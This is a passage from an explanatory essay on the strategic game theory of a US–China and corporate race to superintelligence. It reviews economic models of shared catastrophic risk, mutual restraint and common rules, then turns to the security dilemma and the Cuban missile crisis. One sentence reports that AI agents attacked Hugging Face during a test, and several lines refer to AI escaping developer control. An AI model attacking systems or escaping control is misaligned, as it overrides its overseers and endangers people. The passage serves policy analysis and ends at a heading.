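Political scientists also disagree about how useful it is to know where rivals stand. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, sees haste as the danger, because companies are already cutting corners to keep up. Each could be right about their own concern, since Kreps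 is mostly worried about states misjudging one another and Brundage about unsafe AI.

### How much would the winner get?

The case for racing depends heavily on the gap between winning and losing. In the first table, if the winner got 50 instead of 100, the gap would shrink from 80 points to 30. Racing against a cautious rival would then gain 7.5 points, less than the 10 points lost to added danger, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

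Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". That year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Both described something close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through.

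Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would require a sudden leap in AI ability. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up, or step in before the leader got too far ahead. The AI would also have to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that a larger economy built with AI would let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, whose population is about 7% of America's. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have conquered a country that small. Now even the United States cannot safely invade it, however many more soldiers, factories and warheads it has.

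To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers at the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict. If the attacker's missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. These countermeasures are themselves dangerous, but they make it hard for an attacker to count on winning without retaliation.

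Fearon thinks production delays would also slow the leader, and others argue that espionage would quickly erase a lead. Abraham and colleagues mention that the country in second place might gain more by learning from the first.

Believers in superintelligence can answer that Fearon judges it by what people can imagine. Rendall and colleagues compare this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and point out that being hard to imagine doesn't make something improbable. Fearon anticipates this objection and replies that policy can't be discussed sensibly if analysts may assume any power at all. He adds that nobody could trust even their own government with godlike powers, so the right response would be to destroy the technology everywhere rather than race for it.

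Fearon makes a strong case that a lead in AI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. He accepts that a lead could bring smaller but serious gains. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of a war. Countermeasures also take time to build, so a very sudden advance would be harder to counter. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. His argument therefore reduces what a country could expect to gain from a lead, but not the danger from uncontrolled AI, which makes a trust dilemma more likely.

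But leaders may act on what they believe the prize to be. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. So a government that agrees with Fearon still has to consider whether its rival does.

### Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

American politicians often talk as if their country is in an AI race. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. American companies are competing hard with one another. According to Abraham and colleagues, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to reach AGI first. But a race between companies does not prove that states are racing too, and a contest over AI in general need not be a race to superintelligence.

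Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China and now allows exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions, which would be surprising in an all-out race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

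Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and may profit from government support. This is a reason to check the companies' claims about China, but it doesn't make those claims false.

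Most of the evidence about China comes from its government's public statements and actions, and a state that wanted to win the race in secret would avoid talking about it. But Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need so much computing power that a state probably could not hide it. The lack of visible signs is therefore fairly good evidence that China has no large project now, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it saw an American one.

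Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could start one. In the trust dilemma with the two-thirds threshold, American officials who put the chance of Chinese restraint at 50% would decide to race, even if China had planned to hold back. Chinese officials who saw this would then have good reason to race too, and the Americans would take that as proof they had been right.

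## Does a greater shared danger slow the race?

In the RAND model of an AGI race, raising the danger turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which both countries can safely hold back. This fits a common hope that people will slow down once they are frightened enough. Economists have since built several models of races in which one side's accident would ruin everybody. They disagree about whether the hope is justified, mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer changes by holding back.

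### How the danger can cancel out

Tan (2026) gives the most pessimistic answer in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a study of two states close to AGI. The state that deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and any deployment has a 20% chance of causing one. The leader has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing 1,000, so leading is worth 80 − 200 = −120. The follower gets no prize but faces the same danger, so following is worth −200. Leading has a negative expected value, but it is still 80 points better than following.

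If the catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 instead, leading would be worth −1,920 and following −2,000, so the gap would still be 80. Both payoffs include the same expected loss, which disappears when a state subtracts one from the other. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

In Tan's notation, *V* is the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, π the chance that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. A state prefers to lead when the prize is larger than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*.

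Suppose deploying costs 8 and the follower gets none of the prize. Each state then prefers leading to following if the prize is above 10. But if a catastrophe would cost 1,000, a state expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 260. Tan calls the range between these two prizes the "suicide region", because there each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000, the region runs from 10 to 2,510. The greater danger raises the prize needed to justify deploying, but it doesn't weaken either state's preference for leading.

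The harm from a catastrophe cancels out, but its probability does not. If the probability rises from 20% to 40%, the advantage of leading falls from 80 to 60, because a catastrophe would also destroy the prize.

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't strike first can usually expect peace to continue, an outcome valued at 0. Suppose a first strike had an 80% chance of disarming the enemy, and a failed one would mean a loss of 1,000. Leaving aside losses from carrying out the attack, the strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 250. If failure meant a loss of 10,000, the prize would have to exceed 2,500. Greater danger does deter the state in this case, because it can avoid the danger by waiting.

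### When holding back can change the rival's choice

In Tan's comparison, at least one state always deploys. But suppose that holding back leads the rival to hold back too with probability *q*, and that both states get 0 if neither deploys. If the rival deploys anyway, the cautious state becomes the follower.

With a catastrophe cost of 1,000, holding back is worth −200(1 − *q*) and deploying is worth −120, so holding back is better if *q* is above 0.4. With a cost of 10,000, holding back is worth −2,000(1 − *q*) and deploying is worth −1,920, so *q* only has to be above 0.04. A state that considers its rival almost certain to go ahead might still hold back if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough.

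In Tan's race *q* is 0, and in his nuclear standoff it is 1. Greater danger helps only if restraint has some chance of changing what happens next. This also explains the disagreement with the RAND model, in which the extra danger disappears if both countries hold back. Tan says that model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his describes a race already under way, with the rival speeding up by default.

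That reasonably describes the last weeks before a deployment, but it assumes much of what Tan sets out to show. His main result comes from comparing leading with following only at the moment of deployment, and he leaves the full value of waiting to later research.

### Each side may think it is the safer one

The danger also stops cancelling out if a state thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose its own system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's would have a 30% chance. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 points, following is now worth −300, and leading is 180 points better. If a catastrophe is worth −10,000, leading is 1,080 points better. Tan calls this extra incentive, which grows with the danger, a "saviour premium".

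The table extends the example. The last two columns show how likely the rival must be to reciprocate before restraint is the better choice.

| Danger from the rival's system | Advantage of leading, if a catastrophe costs 1,000 | Advantage of leading, if it costs 10,000 | Reciprocity needed at 1,000 | Reciprocity needed at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | −920 | none | none |
| 20% | 80 | 80 | 40% | 4% |
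| 30% | 180 | 1,080 | 60% | 36% |

If the rival's system is more dangerous, a state needs more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will also hold back, however bad the catastrophe would be. When the stakes are very high, the prize hardly matters and the state wants to make a catastrophe less likely. Holding back replaces the 20% danger from its own system with a danger of 30% × (1 − *q*) from the rival's, where *q* is the chance that the rival also holds back. The new danger is smaller only if *q* is above one third. At such high stakes, a state that thinks its rival is the safer developer should hold back even if the rival never would.

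According to Tan, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' efforts partly by claiming to be better stewards of AI than their rivals. They can't all be right, but if each rival believes it is the safer one, alarming news about AI could make them all hurry.

Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals, would slow the race. Both states might learn that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out in the calculation, and a state that trusts only itself would hurry more. In the table, however, raising the estimated loss from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the required chance of reciprocity from 40% to 4% for equally careful rivals, and from 60% to 36% for a state that distrusts the other's safety work. So a warning could help if the two sides had a way to respond to each other.

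Tan would rather change the payoffs. One proposal is to make the leader put money in escrow and lose it if the system is unsafe. In the original example, a deposit of 400 would add an expected cost of 80 to leading and nothing to following, which cancels the leader's advantage. The deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost one state to ensure that neither state deploys until their combined gains outweigh their combined losses. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and presents the idea mainly as a way to deter smaller disasters.

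His other proposal is to share the prize. If the follower received half, leading and following would both be worth −160, and any cost of deploying would make following the better choice. Either arrangement needs someone who can enforce it against the winner, which would be hard if the winner were a state with complete dominance over its rivals.

### A careful developer may still win

Restraint can also reduce the danger by changing who finishes first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or work as safely as possible, which takes longer but removes the danger. A state that is far enough ahead may work safely and still win.

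In the running example, greater danger favours caution even if the rival never slows down. Suppose two equally matched states are racing. Each is equally likely to lead or follow, so racing is worth −160 on average, halfway between −120 and −200. If one state switches to a perfectly safe but slower approach and still wins with probability *w*, its payoff is 100*w* − 200(1 − *w*), which is better than racing if *w* is above about 13%. With a catastrophe cost of 10,000, *w* only has to be above about 2%.

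In the full model, what happens depends on how far apart the states are and how bad a catastrophe would be:

- If losing control would be costly enough, both take the safe course.
- If it would be less costly and the two states are nearly level, both race, because a small gain in speed could decide the winner.
- In a middle range, the game is a trust dilemma.
- In some cases, the leader slows down and the weaker state races to overtake it.

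As in the RAND model, a smaller prize for the winner makes mutual restraint easier. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes restraint easier.

The 15% is an assumption based loosely on surveys of researchers, and a careful project would surely carry some danger too. The paper calls the safe course a "pause", but a state that had really stopped work could not win, so the result supports careful development more than it supports a moratorium.

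### Stopping where the rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model how rivals respond to each other over time. Two firms advance at the same speed until one decides to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns a continuing profit that grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's improves.

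A firm weighs how much another month's work would raise its profits against the chance of a disaster during that month. If the work would raise all its future profits by 3% and the chance of disaster is 2%, the firm continues. As the technology advances, the gain usually shrinks while the danger stays the same or grows, so eventually the firm would rather stop if its rival stopped too.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point. If one stops there, the other sees that its rival will advance no further and that it alone is now creating the danger, so it stops too. The first firm can predict this before it stops. In the earlier example, this means *q* is 1, because the rival can see the first firm stop and has its own reason to do the same. A more dangerous technology makes both firms stop earlier.

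This reasoning can fail if news of a stop travels slowly. Each firm may race because it expects that, if it stopped, the other would keep racing until it noticed. In the model, such a race continues until disaster. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop. But each firm would prefer to stop second, so both may take the technology somewhat too far while waiting for the other.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that fears its rival will race no matter what. With little trust, both firms race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that will hear quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for that news instead of stopping first, and the rival may reason the same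 way. Monitoring has to become faster still before stopping at once works again.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Firms in the dangerous part of this model would talk this way, but a firm that intended to race could say the same.

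### Keeping pace with safety research

Real companies can slow down without stopping and can speed up again later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to a fixed maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum, and systems below the level it has reached are safe.

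The hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone past the line. If *d* is that distance, the hazard is

λ(*d*) = 0 when *d* ≤ 0, and λ(*d*) = λ₀ + φ(*d*) when *d* > 0.

Here λ₀ is the danger that appears as soon as a firm crosses the line, and φ(*d*) is the extra danger from going further, which starts at zero and never falls as *d* grows. A system beyond the line stays dangerous even if its maker stops improving it. If the hazard is 8% a year and safety research takes four years to catch up, the chance of a disaster in the meantime is 1 − *e*^(−0.32), or about 27%.

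Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate α of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 10%. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by about 10% a year. Suppose also that safety research moves at half of full speed (*g* = 1/2). If both firms stay on the line by developing at that speed, their profits grow by about 5% a year and they avoid the danger altogether.

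To keep the example simple, let the hazard be the same everywhere beyond the line. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs.

| Hazard beyond the line | In the example | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 5% a year | They race, and cannot keep to the safety line for good |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | They may race or keep to the line, depending on what each expects of the other |
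| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 10% a year | They can keep to the line, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Below 5%, the faster growth from racing is worth more to the firms than the safety they give up. Between 5% and 10%, both would be better off on the line, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too. This is the trust dilemma again, played out over time. Each firm can also support restraint by threatening to race if the other does.

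Above 10%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. Dropping from full speed to the line costs it about 10 points of profit growth a year, which is less than the danger it avoids while its rival is still behind and cannot yet build anything dangerous. In Tan's model, the follower could deploy an equally dangerous system at once, so the leader had no such period of reduced danger.

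When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an average, the constant hazard that would make racing from the line as valuable as it is under the growing hazard. The same two cutoffs then apply.

Firms that would stay on the line if they started there may not return to it once they are far past it. If the hazard is 8% a year and firms discount future profits at 15% a year, two firms that are level would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because waiting would mean both slower growth and years of danger.

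Faster safety research favours restraint. If it moved at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and a hazard of 8% would make a leader slow down alone. But when the danger starts at zero on the line and grows steadily beyond it, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger is mild enough, even if safety research moves almost as fast as development.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm deploys its new models after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see them until then. The firm can secretly build a lead before the rival responds. With a hazard of 6% a year and the same discount rate, the two firms can sustain restraint only if the lag is shorter than about 2.1 years. With a hazard of 8%, the lag can be up to about eight years, because a secret lead is worth less when using it is more dangerous. Restraint fails at any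 lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

These year counts come from invented profit and hazard rates, so they show only the direction of each factor's effect. The model may also make hidden systems look safer than they are, because it assumes an AI system cannot do harm until its developer deploys it, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A more basic problem is that the model assumes both firms know exactly where the safety line is. Real developers disagree about whether they have already crossed it, and a firm that thinks it is still below the line will see no reason to slow down.

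### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much time a common rule could gain with three laboratories in a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that beats top human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout. It always devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

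Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from having a powerful system in use, so it builds up each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet understands, so it rises with the speed of progress. The formula is λ = (*h* + *kv*)*e*^(−*S*), where *h* is the state hazard, *k* the step hazard for each unit of progress, *v* the speed of progress and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure but gives more safety knowledge at each stage, and in the main scenario the added knowledge matters more.

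A laboratory that slows down receives its profits later and is less likely to win a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early. Each laboratory also ignores the losses its risk-taking could cause the other two. Gan removes these distortions one at a time.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
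| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The prize contest remains, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest for the prize would by itself achieve 63 of those points, or 91%. If each laboratory already counted all the hazard it added, ending the contest would lower the chance by only 27 points, from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the total. The two shares average 65%. They differ so much because the two distortions reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives three times as much relative weight to anything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

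Restraint by one laboratory lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one laboratory alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction from a common rule. If the laboratory makes a smaller cut, the others may hardly respond. Gan finds that rivals slow down only when the prize is large compared with what a laboratory keeps if it loses.

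Here each laboratory's work adds to the hazard whatever the others do, so the danger does not cancel out as it does in Tan's model. If the contest stays equally fierce, a more dangerous technology makes each month of delay more valuable, and the laboratories slow down. Less danger makes them speed up. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but the laboratories would then race faster, leaving it at 66%. For a similar reason, Gan expects the safety audits in September's White House accord to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

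More competitors make matters worse. Two racing laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and four would spend 95%, the most the model allows. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race to AGI even though they expect to lose by reaching it, much as states do in Tan's suicide region.

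### Could open publication replace a common rule?

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, because its discoveries would help the others just as much. Its research would speed up everyone's progress and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it would have no reason to accept more danger for the sake of speed than the group would choose.

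This is a surprising argument for open science, but it holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately. A laboratory that publishes its findings a few months late, or keeps some of them private, gains a lead, and part of the contest returns. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. He treats catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so his model does not count the danger that criminals or terrorists would use what the laboratories published.

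### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The three laboratories and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from the same example. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. He also assumed that the prize makes up half of what the laboratories stand to gain, that computing power doubles every six months, and that state and step hazard each cause half the danger at full speed. He estimated the effect of safety research by fitting the model to another of the group's judgements, that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

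The 69-month result depends on all of these assumptions. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule would stretch it to 84. Computing power also matters a great deal, because it would grow nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of a laboratory's computing power would be more than everything it had at the start. A long slowdown that also interrupted the supply of chips would look quite different.

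If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the difference would fall from 65% to 44%. The calibration fails if the full-speed chance is below about 12%, because the laboratories would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize to compete for. The AI researchers' median estimate of 10% did not refer to a full-speed takeoff, but someone who thinks 10% is right for that case cannot use Gan's division between the contest and the shared danger.

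A common rule would still help even if it could not last for years. If it could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, takeoff would last 30 months under the best version of the rule, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47% rather than 75%. That is a large improvement, but the policy would still be very dangerous.

### Which assumptions fit AI?

The table compares the assumptions that do most to produce the different answers.

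| Model | Can a player reverse its choice? | What does it see of its rival? | What is the prize? | Does greater danger slow the race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | No, deployment ends the game | It expects the rival to deploy if it waits | Nearly everything goes to the first to deploy | No, if a worse catastrophe would hurt both equally |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | No, each side chooses once | The size of the lead, but not the rival's choice | Anything from no advantage to winner takes all | Yes, once the possible loss is large enough |
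| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | No, a firm that stops cannot restart | When the rival stops, at once or after a delay | Continuing profits, higher for the more advanced firm | Yes, if news travels fast and trust is high enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, firms can change speed at any time | The rival's progress, at once or after a lag | Continuing profits, higher for the more advanced firm | Yes, though in a middle range expectations decide |
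| Gan | No, each laboratory keeps one research share throughout | It does not react to the rivals' progress | One prize that favours early arrival, plus a business each laboratory keeps | Yes, but each laboratory counts only its share of the danger |

Developers can slow or restart their research, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but deployment is harder to undo. So it seems reasonable to use the more hopeful models for the years of development and Tan's for a final sprint, provided the winner would take nearly everything. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser, the prize is smaller and the suicide region shrinks. In Tan's example, giving the follower 40% of the prize would cut the advantage of leading from 80 points to 16.

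Rivals see each other's released systems but know much less about what is running inside the laboratories. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, this limited visibility can keep a race going that danger would otherwise have stopped. A government that wants fear to slow the race would therefore do well to help rivals see more of each other's work while they are still far from deployment.

Waiting until the danger is obvious would also be risky. By then each side may expect the other to deploy within weeks, which would make *q* small. The most advanced systems may be so far ahead of safety research that the firms would rather keep racing than pause.

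## What does the study of war and crisis add?

A government that expects its rival to deploy a very powerful AI system within weeks could race or wait, but it could also threaten the rival, offer it a deal or bomb its data centres. Scholars of war have long studied what leads states to threaten, bargain or attack, and why they sometimes fight when a deal would have left both sides better off.

### How protecting oneself frightens others

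The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that wants only to protect itself buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the weapons are for, so it buys some too, and both end up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if neither wants a war.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because waiting is then dangerous and even a peaceful state may want to strike first. It is also worse when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress alarms neighbours less than a tank division does, because a state cannot use a fortress to invade. Beliefs about whether attacking is easier also matter. In 1914, European generals expected attackers to win quickly, and learned only after the war had begun how much trenches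 and machine guns favoured defenders.

AI may combine both problems. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so a rival cannot easily tell which one a state is building. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be much easier to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. That may hold for an army project in a guarded compound, but it is harder to believe of a company that trains its most powerful model in the same data centres that serve its customers.

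### Why would rational states fight?

James Fearon, who doubts that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence, is best known for work on a more general question: why rational states go to war at all. War is destructive, so there is nearly always some division of the disputed goods that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute 100 points, each has an even chance of winning them all in a war, and each would lose 10 points by fighting. War is worth 40 points to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on such a split.

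Rival states may have private information and a motive to lie about it. If each state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 points from war, and no division of 100 points can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but a state gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing the true source of its confidence might let the other side counter it. For example, Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. The rival could not prove the breach without giving the victim a chance to fix it.

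Rivals may also fight because the good they dispute cannot be divided, like a throne that only one person can occupy. Fearon thought indivisibility explained few wars, because the side that gets the good can usually compensate the other with something else. Control of a superintelligence might be hard to split, but its owner could still share the income.

For AI, the most important of Fearon's explanations is the commitment problem. A state may be unable to bind itself to a promise that both sides want it to keep. This is most dangerous when power is shifting, because the weaker state may later become the stronger one.

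### A promise the rising state cannot make

Suppose two states divide 100 points now and 100 in each of ten later periods, for a total of 1,100. If they fight a war, each side loses 10 points and the winner gets everything from then on. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance later. Its expected payoff from fighting now is 0.5 × 1,100 − 10 = 540 points.

To avoid war, the rising state could hand over all 100 of the present period's points. But once it has grown stronger, a war over the remaining 1,000 points would be worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 10 = 790 to it, so it will not accept less than 790, which leaves at most 210 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 210 = 310 to the declining state, and it attacks.

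The rising state would like to prevent this, since fighting now is worth only 540 points to it as well. If it also promised 45 points in each later period, both sides would get 550. But nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong, so the declining state should accept only if it is about 96% sure that the rising state will keep it.

The table shows how this changes as war becomes more expensive.

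| Cost of war to each side | Fighting now is worth | Peace without a binding promise is worth at most | Trust needed in the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 310 | 96% |
| 50 | 500 | 350 | 75% |
| 100 | 450 | 400 | 33% |
| 125 | 425 | 425 | none |

A smaller shift in power would help too. With a war cost of 10, the two states could reach a deal without any trust if the declining state's later chance of winning were at least 43%.

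*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could solve this problem for AI by credibly committing not to abuse any decisive strategic advantage it gained over its adversaries. If adversaries are very confident that it would gain and abuse such an advantage, the paper finds that reassuring them would be hard, though perhaps feasible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. The paper is more hopeful about the case it argues is more realistic, in which adversaries have doubts and partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. This fits the table, in which a state facing heavy losses in a war needs much less trust than one that thinks it can win with light losses.

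### Threats that leave something to chance

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that the declining state in the example should never start one. They also make threats of all-out nuclear war hard to believe, because a leader who carried one out would probably destroy his own country. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how states could nevertheless use nuclear weapons to pressure each other, through what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still take a step that makes it a little more likely, such as putting forces on alert or sending ships towards a blockade.

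Suppose a state would lose 20 points by backing down in a dispute and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It would rather back down than choose war, but it would accept up to a 2% risk of war to avoid backing down. A rival that would lose 50 points by backing down, and the same 1,000 in a war, would accept up to 5%. If the two keep raising the risk, the first should give way at 2%. Schelling called this kind of contest brinkmanship. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, on which climbers roped together cannot be sure where they will start to slide.

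The threat works only if the danger is real, so some of these contests will end in disaster even if both leaders judge their moves perfectly. Ten steps that each carry a 1% risk of war together carry a risk of nearly 10%. An AI race can work similarly if one side pushes on with an unsafe system, hoping to frighten the other into concessions. But a developer may not be able to recall a system that has escaped its control, whereas a navy can call off a blockade when the other side gives way.

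### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered a small group of advisers, later known as ExComm, which considered several responses.

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the missiles | It carried little immediate risk of war | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have got away with something Kennedy had publicly warned him not to do |
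| Approach Khrushchev or Castro privately | It might have settled the matter quietly | Soviet crews could have used the delay to finish the missile sites |
| Blockade Cuba | It put pressure on Khrushchev without killing anyone | It could not remove the missiles already there |
| Bomb the missile sites | It could destroy most of the missiles quickly | It would kill Soviet soldiers and might miss some missiles |
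| Invade | It could remove the missiles and Castro's government | It was the most likely to start a war with the Soviet Union |

At first, Kennedy and most of the group leaned towards an air strike. Over the next few days, its drawbacks became clearer. His military advisers could promise to destroy at most 90% of the known missiles, and the rest might be fired at American cities. The strike would also kill Soviet soldiers, which would put Khrushchev under heavy pressure to retaliate, perhaps in Berlin. Some advisers also disliked the idea of a surprise attack on a small country, which reminded them of Pearl Harbor.

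A blockade left the next move to Khrushchev and still let Kennedy order an air strike later if it failed. Kennedy announced it on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, but work on the missile sites continued.

On 26 October, Khrushchev wrote that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, he publicly demanded that it also withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months if Moscow kept quiet about it. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal on 28 October. For years, most Americans believed that Kennedy had won by standing firm, because they did not know he had also agreed to remove the missiles from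 Turkey.

Much of what happened that week was outside either leader's control. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow, killing its pilot. ExComm had earlier agreed to answer such an attack by bombing an anti-aircraft site, but Kennedy held back. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles went to escort it home.

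American warships were also dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, although historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing it. Cuba itself held over 40,000 Soviet troops, several times as many as the Americans thought, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invasion force.

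### Rules for a crisis, and the part luck played

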